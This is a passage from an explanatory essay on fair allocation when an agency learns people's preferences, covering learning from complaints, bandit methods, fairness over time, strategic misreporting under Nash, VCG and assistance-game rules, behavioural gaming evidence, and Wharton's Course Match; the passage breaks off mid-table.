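1. The agency guesses a value for every slot and every group, choosing from the middle of the values that are still possible.
2. It uses a version of Round-Robin to find a timetable that would be EF1 if the guess were right, and the groups use that timetable.
3. If nobody has a justified complaint, it keeps the timetable.
4. If a group complains, it discards every set of values for that group under which the complaint would be false, and guesses again.

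Each complaint rules out the current guess, since the timetable would have been EF1 if the guess had been right. To rule out many other values at the same time, the agency encloses a group's remaining possible values in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per slot, and guesses the values at its centre. A complaint then eliminates at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agency draws a smaller one around the rest, which always contains the true values. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of groups and slots. The agency can find a fair timetable long before it knows anyone's true values, because many wrong guesses also lead to one. The method works for chores as well as goods.

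Learning can be slow even with a polynomial bound. With 21 slots, the standard guarantee is only that each new ellipsoid is about 2% smaller than the last. Halving the possible range of all 21 values could take about 640 complaints from a single group, or twelve years at one a week. Real complaints are probably more informative than the worst case, but the guarantee is more useful for a computer cluster that reallocates every second than for a laboratory.

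Additive values also don't suit a group that needs unbroken runs of slots. To avoid having to value every possible bundle, Liu and colleagues consider only timetables that divide the week into one unbroken block per group. They cite a theorem by Ayumi Igarashi that some such timetable is always EF1, as long as no slot is worse than nothing. The agency then needs to learn the values of only 231 blocks, and the number of rounds is again polynomial. However, nobody has found a fast way to compute an EF1 timetable of this kind, even from known values.

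### Hearing less, or hearing everything

If the agency learns only that a timetable is unfair to somebody, it can't tell whose values it has misjudged. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of proposals it needs can then grow exponentially with the number of groups, even if all groups have identical values and every slot is worth 0 or 1. With 100 groups and 200 slots, their formula gives a worst case of at least about a trillion proposals. A small laboratory could try every way of dividing its slots into unbroken blocks. For three groups and 21 slots there are about 1,500 ways, and by Igarashi's theorem at least one is fair.

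If the agency hears every justified complaint, it can build the timetable one slot at a time. It proposes giving the next slot to each group in turn, and settles on a group whose getting it draws no complaint. If every choice draws a complaint, some groups must form a circle, each envying the next, so the agency gives each of them the share it envies and tries again. For 100 groups and 200 slots, this takes at most about 600 million proposals. The method doesn't require additive values.

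The method is awkward because one group has almost the whole laboratory in the first weeks. The groups need a complete timetable every week, so the agency has to put the slots it hasn't placed yet somewhere. It gives them all to one of three designated groups, repeats the test with the other two, and ignores complaints that involve the group holding the extra slots. By contrast, the method that uses one complaint at a time only proposes timetables that would be fair if the agency's current guess were right.

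### Asking one agent

Complaints cost the agency nothing to collect, but surveys and visits cost money. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider an agency that gives each agent one good per period and can ask only one agent how much they valued it. The answer is the agent's true utility plus random noise. The agency wants to follow the maximin rule, so it has to decide both which good to give each agent and whom to ask.

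For each agent and good, it keeps an average of past answers and a margin of error. In the version they simulated, the range after $t$ periods and $k$ answers is

$$\text{average} \pm \sqrt{\frac{6\sigma^2\ln t}{k}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise. If $\sigma = 1$, the margin after 100 periods is 2.6 for a good with four answers and 1.1 for one with 25.

The agency chooses the allocation that would be best for the worst-off agent if every utility were at the top of its range. This gives little-tested goods a chance of being tried. The agency then questions whichever agent would be worst off if every utility were at the bottom of its range.

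The agency needs both optimistic and pessimistic estimates of what the goods are worth. Suppose two agents have the same tastes and three goods are worth 3, 2 and 1 to each of them. The agency should hand out the first two, so the worse-off agent's utility depends on the second-best good. If the agency always asks about the good with the second-highest optimistic estimate, it can alternate between the best good and the worst. It never asks about the middle good, whose optimistic estimate stays the highest because it is untested. Under the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, the pessimistic estimate of an untested good keeps falling until the agency has to ask about it. In their simulation of this example, regret flattened out under their method and grew steadily under two methods that used only optimistic estimates.

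They prove that expected regret grows at most in proportion to $\log T$, which only doubles between 100 periods and 10,000, provided there is a clear gap between the best allocations and the rest. But the constant multiplying the logarithm is large. With two agents, three goods with these values and $\sigma = 1$, the bound exceeds the regret from choosing wrongly every time for about the first 6,500 periods. The simulations are better evidence that the method is practical, but they use artificial utilities and at most a handful of agents.

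To minimise the largest envy instead, the agency questions two agents per period and reverses the procedure. It first picks the allocation with the least envy on the optimistic view, then questions the pair whose envy could be greatest. Regret again grows with $\log T$. In this version goods have a common underlying quality, so one agent's experience of a good helps to predict how much another would like it. If tastes were entirely personal, the agency would have to let Ben use Ana's machine to find out whether he envies her for it.

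### Fairness over time

Early work on learning while dividing fairly came from shared computer clusters, whose users often don't know how much computing power they need. Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness*, call an allocation fair if every user does at least as well as with a fixed share of their own. An agency can't always guarantee this in every round, because to discover that somebody needs less than their fixed share, it has to try giving them less, and sometimes it will give them too little. Kandasamy and colleagues therefore require only that a user's total shortfall grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In some versions of their method, each trial round serves only one user. An agency that knows the general form of users' needs can instead estimate them generously, which leaves some machines idle but makes it very likely that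 nobody's total falls below what the fixed share would have given.

*Learning Competitive Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Bandit Feedback* (Guo, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to several resources, such as processors and memory, which users would trade if they could. The agency learns to allocate them as that trade would, and its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

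Another approach is to make fairness over time the goal from the start. Kumar and Yeoh (2026), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, present a framework called DECAF. Each agent learns by trial to estimate the long-run utility of every action open to it, such as taking a particular resource. A second estimate predicts how far the action would reduce the variance of the utilities that all agents have accumulated so far. The central agency scores each action as

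$$(1-\beta)\times\text{utility estimate} + \beta\times\text{fairness estimate}$$

and chooses the feasible combination of actions with the highest total score. An agent that has fallen behind gets a higher fairness estimate for an action that would help it catch up.

Kumar and Yeoh tried three ways of learning the scores. The agents can learn the combined score directly. They can also learn the two estimates separately, which lets the agency change $\beta$ later without retraining. An agency that already has a preference model can keep it and learn only the fairness estimate.

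DECAF was tested in five simulated environments against FEN and SOTO, two earlier methods for learning fair behaviour. In one environment, four agents move around a grid with one job that only one of them can hold at a time.

| Method | Total utility | Utility of worst-off agent | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, separate estimates | 88.6 | 18.1 | 13 |
| FEN | 94.9 | 0 | 1,683 |
| SOTO, first fairness formula | 0 | 0 | 0 |
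| SOTO, second fairness formula | 80.6 | 4.9 | 242 |

FEN's total is the highest because the job is almost never vacant, but at least one agent gets nothing. One version of SOTO reaches perfect equality because no agent ever earns anything. Kumar and Yeoh note that equality measures can lead to this failure because everyone starts at zero, so any allocation appears to reduce fairness. They start the agents with small random amounts to prevent it.

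In a harder environment, ten agents compete for resources that make their owners faster, so early winners tend to keep winning. Learning the combined score gave a total utility of 140 and left the worst-off agent with 3.6. Learning separate estimates and putting more weight on fairness gave a total of 108 and left the worst-off agent with 8.9. No earlier method had a total above 48 or left the worst-off agent with more than 1.7.

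These margins probably overstate DECAF's advantage, because FEN and SOTO were designed for agents that act independently, and Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to central allocation. The simulations also supply everyone's utility on a common scale, which a real agency couldn't infer from choices alone.

### Which debts can an agency repay?

Two groups that want the same night can't both have it this week, but they can take turns. An agency that judges fairness over several weeks can therefore treat people equally when a single round wouldn't allow it. This works only when a later share can make up for the loss. A group that misses a night in March can have two in April, but that won't help if its grant application was due in March.

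The agency must also decide how long past allocations should count. Kumar and Yeoh discount past utilities, partly because each new allocation changes a long average so little that the agents learn nothing from it. Discounting also shrinks old shortfalls. If the agency multiplies past utilities by 0.9 each week, a shortfall of 10 counts as only 0.04 a year later. A group that did badly throughout its first year would start the third with almost no claim to compensation for it.

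Future supply may not allow the agency to catch up anyway. *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (2026) considers goods that arrive one at a time, as flats do, when the agency knows nothing about the goods still to come. No deterministic rule can guarantee everyone any fixed fraction of a proportional share, however small, even if the calculation allows each person a fixed number of extra goods. The proof uses arrivals chosen to exploit the rule's earlier decisions, so a real housing agency should fare better. But it still can't guarantee that later vacancies will compensate a family that loses out today.

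### Who bears the cost of experiments?

Regret is the total shortfall across all groups, so ten bad weeks for one group count the same as one bad week for each of ten groups. An agency that cares about the difference has to record who took part in which trials, and either rotate the trials or compensate the groups that fared worst in them.

Rotation is reasonable in a laboratory because the groups that put up with the trials also get the better timetable afterwards. But a family may live in its flat for ten years, and what the agency learns from a bad match mostly helps later applicants. It would be hard to justify giving a family a flat the agency expects to suit it badly just to improve a preference model. Short trial stays would do less harm, and so would learning from lotteries. If two families have equal claims and the agency would have drawn lots anyway, the draw gives it useful evidence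 about both kinds of match without reducing either family's chances.

### People who don't complain

Liu and colleagues point out that in practice EF1 can mean either that nobody has grounds for serious envy or that nobody feels enough envy to complain. They think an agency may reasonably keep a timetable until somebody complains, and accept that the agency may therefore settle on one that isn't EF1.

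Learning from complaints works if the silent groups are content. But a new group may not know that it is allowed to object, or may not want to annoy the people it shares a building with. To envy another group, it must also know what that group received and what it would be worth, and a group that has never had a daytime slot may not know this. The agency's guess about a silent group never improves, because only the group's own complaints can correct it. Meanwhile, the agency keeps adjusting the timetable to suit the groups that do complain, and its preference model is most accurate for those that complain most, even if every complaint is honest.

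An agency that sees only totals is in an even worse position. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem under Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies learning under the sum rule when the agency observes only the total utility in each round. This feedback can be enough to find an allocation with a high total, but the agency can't tell from it whether one group is getting nothing.

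In the method of Bhattacharya and colleagues, by contrast, the longer the agency goes without hearing from an agent about that agent's current share, the more it lowers its pessimistic estimate of the agent's utility, until that agent is the next one it asks. An agency that relies on complaints could borrow this rule and spend part of its time visiting the groups it has heard from least.

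## Will people change their behaviour to get a larger share?

Complaints, bookings and survey answers show what people want only if people don't use them to influence what the agency gives them. Once people know that their behaviour determines their share, they have as much reason to distort that behaviour as they would have to lie if the agency asked for their preferences directly.

Under the Nash rule, Ben gets all of Y and a sixth of X, worth 5 to him. Suppose he behaves as though he valued X at 7 and Y at 3. When the agency offers him X or Y, he takes X 98% of the time instead of 88%. When it offers him Y or three sevenths of X, he picks each half the time, although he actually values Y as much as two thirds of X. The agency now maximises $8x(10-7x)$, so Ana's part of X falls from five sixths to five sevenths. Ben gets the rest, and his true utility rises to $6 \times 2/7 + 4 = 5.71$.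 The agency still estimates that Ben's share is worth 5 to him, so it sees nothing wrong.

| What X seems to be worth to Ben, out of 10 | Ben's share | Ben's true utility | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 17% of X, all of Y | 5 | 6.67 |
| 7 | 29% of X, all of Y | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 7.9 | 37% of X, all of Y | 6.20 | 5.06 |
| 8.1 | 63% of X | 3.75 | 5 |

Ben's exaggeration fails in the last row because he now seems to care more about X, relative to Y, than Ana does. The rule gives him most of X and gives her Y, which leaves him worse off than if he had been honest. To gain the most from exaggerating, he has to know roughly what Ana wants. Ana can't gain in the same way, because as long as she seems keener on X than an honest Ben, she gets five sixths of it however strongly she pretends to want it.

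The sum rule is easier to exploit. Ben can keep the same trade-offs and choose as consistently as the careful Ben, who received everything as a result.

### Gibbard's theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this is a very demanding requirement. A strategy is *dominant* if it is at least as good for a person as any other, whatever everyone else does. The theorem covers procedures in which people's actions determine the outcome without chance. If at least three outcomes are possible, the only such procedures that guarantee everyone a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences, are dictatorships, in which one person can secure any of the outcomes.

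The actions can be bookings, clicks or routes through a building as well as votes or reports, so the theorem still applies when a preference model replaces a form. Lotteries don't help much either. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the analysis to procedures that involve chance. Broadly, the strategyproof ones are random mixtures of procedures that only one person can influence and procedures with only two possible outcomes.

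The theorem is less discouraging for private shares than for collective decisions, because it applies when people can have any preferences about the whole allocation, including what others get. If families care only about their own flat, the agency can let them choose in a fixed order from the flats that remain. No family can gain by taking a flat it likes less, and no family dictates the whole allocation. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, cite a result that for indivisible goods, every rule that is both strategyproof and Pareto efficient works by letting people choose in order. With such a rule the agency doesn't need to infer preferences, but the last family has to take what the others left, however great its need.

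### Limiting the gain

An agency could accept some manipulation if people gain little from it. Under the Nash rule, nobody can more than double their utility by misrepresenting their preferences, and Ben can gain at most 25% by exaggerating. Bei and colleagues credit earlier work with the doubling limit for divisible goods like X and Y, and extend it to a good whose parts differ, such as a stretch of time. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves the same limit for people who decide together how to spend a shared budget.

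The limit on what an agent can gain by lying is much weaker if each agent must receive one unbroken piece. Bei and colleagues prove that under any envy-free rule of this kind, the possible gain grows in proportion to the number of agents. Their proof concerns continuous time and strict envy-freeness, but a laboratory that gives each group a single block of slots may face a similar problem.

When goods are divisible, throwing some of them away can remove the incentive entirely. The Partial Allocation rule, which Cole and colleagues proposed in 2013, starts from the Nash allocation and gives each person only a fraction of their share. The more their presence harms the others, the smaller the fraction. Without Ben, Ana would get both goods, worth 10 to her, and with him she gets 6.67, so Ben keeps two thirds of his Nash share. By the same calculation, Ana keeps half of hers. If Ben exaggerates,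 Ana's utility falls, which lowers the fraction he keeps and cancels his gain. But each ends up with a utility of 3.33, compared with 5 under an equal split.

Bei and colleagues also describe rules in between. One limits the gain from lying to 41% and guarantees everyone at least 61% of their utility under the Nash rule. They think fairness and efficiency should come first, because a good lie is hard to compute and requires information about other people. That is reasonable for a single division among strangers. But when the agency allocates every week, Ben can find a good lie by exaggerating a little more each time until his share suddenly gets worse, then going back a step.

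### One machine acting for several people

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied the same problem as an *assistance game*, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it doesn't know at first. In the usual version, as in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), one person and one machine receive the same reward, so the person has no reason to mislead the machine. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version with several people who want different things. Each person first acts for themselves while the machine watches. The machine then infers what they want and acts to maximise their total reward, but each person would rather it maximised their own.

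Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's theorems to this game. If people care little about the rewards from their own demonstrations, the only deterministic strategyproof methods are dictatorships and methods with just two possible outcomes.

They also tested a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward function to everyone's pooled demonstrations. Two simulated people each took 40 steps around a grid of 30 squares with three kinds of feature. The second person valued the first two features almost equally and didn't care about the third. They did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person valued only the first feature, but when the first person valued only the third, they did better by taking a route they would never have chosen on their own. The second person's behaviour therefore changed with the first person's preferences, although the method treats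 demonstrations as evidence of the demonstrator's preferences alone.

The manipulation works because the fitted model reproduces the average of the demonstrations. Suppose an agency decides how many evenings a week the technician works by averaging two groups' bookings. One group books one evening. The other wants the technician to work three, so it books five, which brings the average to three. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the paper, shows that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration even in more complicated cases, so the difficulty of the calculation gives little protection against manipulation.

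### When do people act honestly?

Booking five evenings has a cost if the group has to staff them. Fickinger and colleagues capture this by adding the direct reward from a person's own actions, with weight $\beta$, to the reward from what the machine does later:

$$\beta R_i(\text{own actions}) + R_i(\text{machine's actions}).$$

For a single choice, suppose the machine's decision can be worth at most $M$ to anyone, and that choosing something other than one's favourite loses at least $\gamma$. Lying then gains at most $M$ and loses at least $\beta\gamma$, so nobody benefits from it if $\beta$ is greater than $M/\gamma$. This is true for any method the machine uses, not only a dictatorship. In the paper's grid example, the second person became honest when $\beta$ was above about 100.

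Smaller personal losses also discourage people from misrepresenting their preferences. When three people vote on three options and chance breaks ties, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to vote against their favourite. If each voter also receives the option they voted for, and it matters to them as much as the collective choice, the proportion falls to a ninth.

The condition for complete honesty is hard to meet when goods are scarce. Suppose a research group values its favourite slot at 10 and the next best at 9. A bound in the first version of the paper implies that if the group makes over 100 choices of its own for each decision by the agency, it can't gain by making misleading choices more than 10% of the time. If the agency's decision fixes the timetable for a year, it counts 52 times as much, and the bound requires 5,200 weekly choices, or a century of bookings.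 This is a worst case, and most groups would be honest sooner. But an agency can meet the condition only by leaving nearly all of the allocating to the groups.

A food bank might come close if charities choose most of their own food each week and the agency assigns only the remainder. In housing, filling in a form or clicking on a listing gives a family almost nothing directly, while the flat it gets may be its home for decades. Patients who need a kidney can't try several and choose between them.

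The argument also depends on misleading behaviour being unpleasant, but some exaggeration isn't. When Ben takes X 98% of the time, he is taking the good he prefers. If his occasional choices of Y were mistakes, pretending to be keener on X makes him better off even before the agency allocates anything. He loses out only in the other kind of trial, when he accepts three sevenths of X, worth 2.57 to him, instead of Y, worth 4.

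Even honest choices may show only what people like best. In an example from Fickinger and colleagues, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it for themselves. The researchers propose rewarding each person only for options they haven't chosen before, so that people work down their lists and reveal a full ranking. The resulting distortion can still grow slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

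### Charging for the loss to others

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without requiring thousands of trial choices. The *VCG mechanism*, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, applies the sum rule and charges each person for the loss their presence causes everyone else. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities are the amounts of money they would pay. Ana gets X and Ben gets Y. Without Ana, Ben would have had both goods, worth £10 to him instead of £4, so she pays £6. Without Ben, Ana would have had both, worth £10 to her instead of £8, so he pays £2. After paying, each is £2 better off.

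If Ben pretends to value X at £7, nothing changes for him, although Ana's bill goes up by £1. If he pretends to value it at £9, he gets both goods, worth £10 to him, but pays £10 for Ana's loss, so he gains nothing. Ben's behaviour changes his bill only if it changes what he gets.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) combines these payments with inferred preferences. A planner needs households to shift their electricity use, and each household bears a cost that it would struggle to state in money. In the one-shot version, the planner asks each household to compare $K$ pairs of allocations, chosen to be as informative as possible. It fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each household's answers, then uses the estimated costs to compute the allocation and payments. With high probability, a household's gain from answering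 dishonestly is within a limit that shrinks with the square root of $K$. The same limit applies to what an honest household can lose by taking part, and the total cost to all households is close to the lowest possible.

In the repeated version, the planner alternates between asking households questions and allocating resources, and the allocation phases get longer. If each round of questions takes 60 periods, the first allocation phase lasts 50 periods and the fourth lasts 100. During the questions, the planner pays households a fixed amount, whatever they answer. The total gain from lying over $T$ periods grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so the average gain per period halves each time $T$ increases eightfold.

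Landolt and colleagues simulated households whose true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with 1,000 questions each. When the planner paid households their estimated costs, a household that answered as though its parameters were 0.2 higher could gain up to $0.22. With VCG payments, none of the four distortions they tested gained a household more than $0.03.

These guarantees need a lot of data. For the laboratory's preference model, which describes each group with 41 numbers, the theorem requires more than 861 comparisons from each group. The method also assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that the planner knows how noisy everyone's choices are. If the planner misjudges the noise, an honest household's estimated costs will be wrong, and the household may do better by distorting its answers to correct the error.

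Public agencies often can't use payments. The law in most countries forbids selling kidneys, and charging families for priority on a housing list would defeat the list's purpose. Payments also favour richer families, as other comparisons in money do. The payments usually don't add up to zero, either. Ana and Ben pay the agency £8 for goods worth £12 to them, and returning the money in a way that depended on their behaviour could bring back the incentive to lie.

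An agency could require queuing or paperwork instead, but nobody benefits from the time people spend on these. If waiting reduced Ana's and Ben's utilities by the same amounts as the payments, their combined utility would be 4, far below the 10 from an equal split. Payments would work better in a laboratory whose groups all have grants and similar budgets.

### Large numbers

Ben gains by exaggerating because he is half of the market, so his behaviour changes the prices. The Nash allocation can be read as the result of people buying goods with equal budgets. If Ben is honest, X costs 1.2 and Y costs 0.8. If he acts as though he valued X at 7, X costs 1.4 and Y costs 0.6, so he can buy all of Y and have more left to spend on X.

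Now suppose there are 1,000 people like Ana, 1,000 like Ben, and 1,000 units of each good, so one person's behaviour hardly affects the prices. If one person like Ben exaggerates, the agency spends his whole budget on X and gives him five sixths of a unit. That is worth 5 to him, no more than he would get by being honest. For the same reason, one mechanism for allocating university courses is hard to manipulate when there are many students.

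Large numbers protect the agency only if people act separately. If all 1,000 people like Ben exaggerate together, the prices again become 1.4 and 0.6, and each of them gains as much as Ben did alone. Advice on how to do this can spread quickly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, report that over 50,000 websites seemed to contain the phrase "hack your credit score". The protection is also weaker when the goods are particular flats in one district and only a few families want each one.

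### Evidence that people do it

People change their behaviour even when the stakes are small. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked 750 people to listen to songs on a custom-built music player. Participants told that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who didn't. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted to algorithms in daily life, for example by ignoring songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

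These listeners were mostly trying to help the algorithm learn their tastes, and one person getting a song didn't take it away from anyone else. People have a stronger incentive to change their behaviour when public benefits are at stake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, after local officials learned the formula for benefit eligibility, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

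Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment in Kenya, where lenders already use phone records to decide who gets credit. They installed an app on the phones of 1,557 people and first recorded their normal phone use. In some later weeks, they paid participants to change a single behaviour, such as sending more texts, to see how easily people could change it. In other weeks, they offered up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. Participants found outgoing messages easier to change than incoming ones, and simple habits easier than complex patterns.

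They used these measurements to build a decision rule that accounts for gaming. An ordinary rule gives each behaviour the weight that best predicts the outcome in past data. They instead chose the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them, so their rule relies less on behaviour that is easy to fake. When participants learned how the rule worked, the accuracy of ordinary rules fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for theirs.

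The experiment predicted personal characteristics rather than preferences, and some of its predictions were poor. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. The experiment is still good evidence that people will change their recorded behaviour for a modest reward, and that an agency can prepare for this. A laboratory could apply the same idea by giving more weight to the hours a group actually ran a machine than to the hours it booked, since a group can easily book more time than it needs.

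### Unequal skill

Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability find it 2.5 times easier to game a rule than people at the 10th. Such differences can change who ranks above whom, so the agency can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from every score. People who reported advanced technical skills found gaming about 10% easier than others, so most of the difference came from things the survey didn't measure.

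Suppose a housing agency scores need from people's behaviour, and that applicants who are less skilled at gaming the system add 1 point to their scores while more skilled applicants add 2.5. A more skilled applicant then ranks ahead of a less skilled one whose true need is less than 1.5 points greater. An applicant who doesn't know that the agency is watching adds nothing and falls further behind. This is a reason to value strategyproof rules for their fairness as well as their accuracy, because people don't lose out by failing to game a system when gaming it can't help them.

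Agencies often respond by keeping the rule secret or by using records that people created for other purposes. Old booking logs are fairly reliable if nobody knew at the time that they would affect future shares, but that protection ends once the agency starts using them. Secrecy also tends to favour people with contacts inside the agency or money for a consultant, because they find out the rule first. Björkegren and colleagues add that the law may require disclosure, as European data protection rules do for some automated decisions. People who can't see how an agency uses its model of them also have reason to fear that it will use the model against them, so they may hide their preferences even when honesty would get them a better share.

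Publishing the rule gives everyone the same information, but some people can use it better than others. An agency could reduce this difference by explaining in plain language which actions affect an applicant's share, and by helping those who struggle with the system. It could also compare the shares of people whose circumstances are similar but who have different amounts of experience with the system. If experienced applicants consistently get larger shares, the agency may be rewarding their skill at using the system.

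## Do learned models help when people report their preferences badly?

Students who try to report their preferences honestly can still make mistakes. At Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, one semester's courses can combine into hundreds of millions of schedules. No student can rank them all, so the school infers each student's ranking from a short form, and a mistake on the form can put a student in the wrong courses. Researchers have studied this problem in a theory of fair division, then in a laboratory experiment, and then in everyday use, and have since tried to correct the mistakes with machine learning.

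### Equal budgets for seats that don't divide

Buying with equal budgets produces the Nash allocation when goods are divisible, but when the goods are whole seats, there may be no price at which demand matches supply. Suppose a course has one seat, and two students with 5,000 points of artificial money each want it above everything else. Both try to buy it at any price up to 5,000, and neither can afford it at a higher price. If one of them has 5,001 points instead, only that student can buy the seat at a price of 5,001.

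The economist Eric Budish turned this idea into a mechanism in 2011, called *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, or A-CEEI. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, describe its four steps:

1. Students report their preferences.
2. The school gives every student the same budget plus a small random amount.
3. A computer searches for prices at which the demand for each course roughly fits its seats.
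4. Each student gets the affordable schedule that ranks highest in their own report.

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, give the formula for how rough the fit can be. Let $z_j$ be the number of seats by which demand for course $j$ misses its capacity, ignoring empty seats in courses that cost nothing. Some set of prices always achieves

$$\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2} \le \frac{\sqrt{\sigma m}}{2},$$

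where $m$ is the number of courses and $\sigma$ is either $m$ or twice the most courses a student can take, whichever is smaller. With 25 courses and five per student, the limit is 7.9, so one course could be seven students over, or all 25 could be off by one. The limit doesn't grow with the number of students, which makes it unimportant in a large school.

Nearly equal budgets also limit envy. Suppose all budgets are between 5,000 and 5,500 points, and Ana envies Ben's five courses. They must have cost more than her budget, so they cost more than 5,000 points together, and the most expensive one cost more than 1,000. Ben had at most 5,500 points, so his other four courses cost less than 4,500. Ana could have afforded those four but got courses she ranked at least as high, so she doesn't envy them. The allocation is therefore EF1. Unlike the guarantee for Round-Robin, this one doesn't require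 additive utilities, but it does require Ana's report to be right, because the computer uses it to choose her courses.

Wharton's version, Course Match, adds two steps. It raises the prices of overfull courses until none exceeds its capacity, then increases everyone's budget a little and lets students take leftover seats in turn.

The mechanism needs only a ranking of schedules from each student, so it doesn't compare one student's utility with another's. But Wharton students enter numbers to produce that ranking. They give each course a value of up to 100 and can adjust the value of any pair, such as by subtracting a large amount for two accounting courses that cover the same material. The computer adds these numbers up for every schedule, much as a laboratory might add up the values of slots and adjacent pairs.

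### What Wharton students got wrong

Before the school adopted the mechanism, Budish and Kessler tested whether students could fill in its form well enough for the mechanism to work. They had no record of students' true preferences to compare with the forms, so they showed each student up to 19 pairs of complete schedules and asked which one they preferred in each pair. They treated these answers as the truth, reasoning that choosing between two schedules is much easier than putting numbers on 25 courses. Paying students to act on invented preferences, as economists often do when true preferences are unknown, would have shown only whether students could copy numbers onto a form.

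In late 2011, 132 MBA students took part in the experiment in eight sessions. Each student tried to build a schedule from 25 real courses, once with A-CEEI and once with Wharton's existing auction, in which students bid points for seats. The auction was known to leave some students who narrowly lost a bid with many useless points at graduation. Afterwards, students compared their two schedules with each other, and compared each with schedules that other students had received under the same mechanism, which showed whether they envied anyone.

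| | A-CEEI better | Auction better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred schedule, by direct comparison | 56 | 42 | 34 |
| Preferred schedule, by the form | 79 | 35 | 18 |
| Less envy, by direct comparison | 40 | 23 | 69 |
| Less envy, by the form | 35 | 4 | 93 |

The lead of 56 to 42 is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time. For envy, that figure is about 2%, so the evidence is stronger. More students preferred A-CEEI in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were tied.

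A-CEEI looks much better when judged by students' forms than when students compare the results directly. This is partly due to the selection effect, because the computer tends to pick courses that students overrated on the form, while students in the auction bid without using it. A school that judged A-CEEI by the form data would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Budish and Kessler treat the form results as an upper limit on what A-CEEI could achieve if students reported perfectly.

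The forms agreed with 84% of the direct comparisons, and with 92% of those in which the student expressed a strong preference. Three quarters of the students contradicted their own form at least once. Most students made no adjustments for pairs, although 300 were possible.

Students were worse at reporting how strongly they preferred a course than at putting courses in order. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses, and another contains the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. The order alone shows that the first schedule is better. If one schedule contains the top two courses and the eighth to tenth, and the other contains the third to seventh, the answer depends on how much better the top two are. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely in comparisons of the second kind. In some of these, the two schedules were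 closer in value, but the difference was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler adjusted for the gap between the schedules' values on the form. A-CEEI uses only the order of schedules, but an agency that builds that order by adding up numbers for single courses still depends on how strongly people say they prefer each course, which they report less well than the order.

Students couldn't say on the form that they wanted a class every day from Monday to Thursday, or no long gaps between classes. Contradictions were somewhat more common when only the schedule that the form ranked lower had one of these features. Students with above-average grades contradicted themselves slightly less often. Both differences were only marginally significant, but if the second is real, students with lower grades lose more from a complicated form.

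Participants in the experiment did not receive the courses they chose, so some may not have tried hard. Budish and Kessler argue that careless answers would make a real difference between the mechanisms harder to detect rather than create a false one, and that seems right. Budish has a stake in the company that later grew out of Wharton's software.

Wharton introduced Course Match in autumn 2013. The share of students who got none of the 20 most popular courses fell from 32% to 13%, and the share who got three or more fell from 5% to zero. The share who agreed that the system allocated classes fairly rose from 28% to 65%. These figures compare different years, and the school had also trained students to use the form, especially how to report the strength of their preferences. The school also began showing students the final prices, because students in the experiment had found the mechanism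 opaque.

A method that works for MBA students may not work for other students. Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* that Wharton encourages students to study a 12-page manual, which is a lot to ask of undergraduates in every subject. They also object that equal budgets ignore priority, such as that of a student who needs a course to graduate. In their own survey of computer science students at the University of Massachusetts, they filtered out courses that didn't suit the student's year or interests and asked only for a rating of each remaining course. They received 700 usable responses. This kind of survey is easier to fill in, but it doesn't record how the value of one course depends on which others a student gets.

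### Correcting the form with a few questions

Soumalias and colleagues propose keeping the form and adding the kind of question that Budish and Kessler used to check it. Their *Machine Learning-powered Course Match* fits a preference model to each student's form and calculates provisional prices. Each student then chooses between pairs of schedules they could afford at those prices, and the system updates that student's model after each answer. Finally, it runs Course Match on the corrected models.

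They illustrate this with a student who can take two of four courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2 together.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
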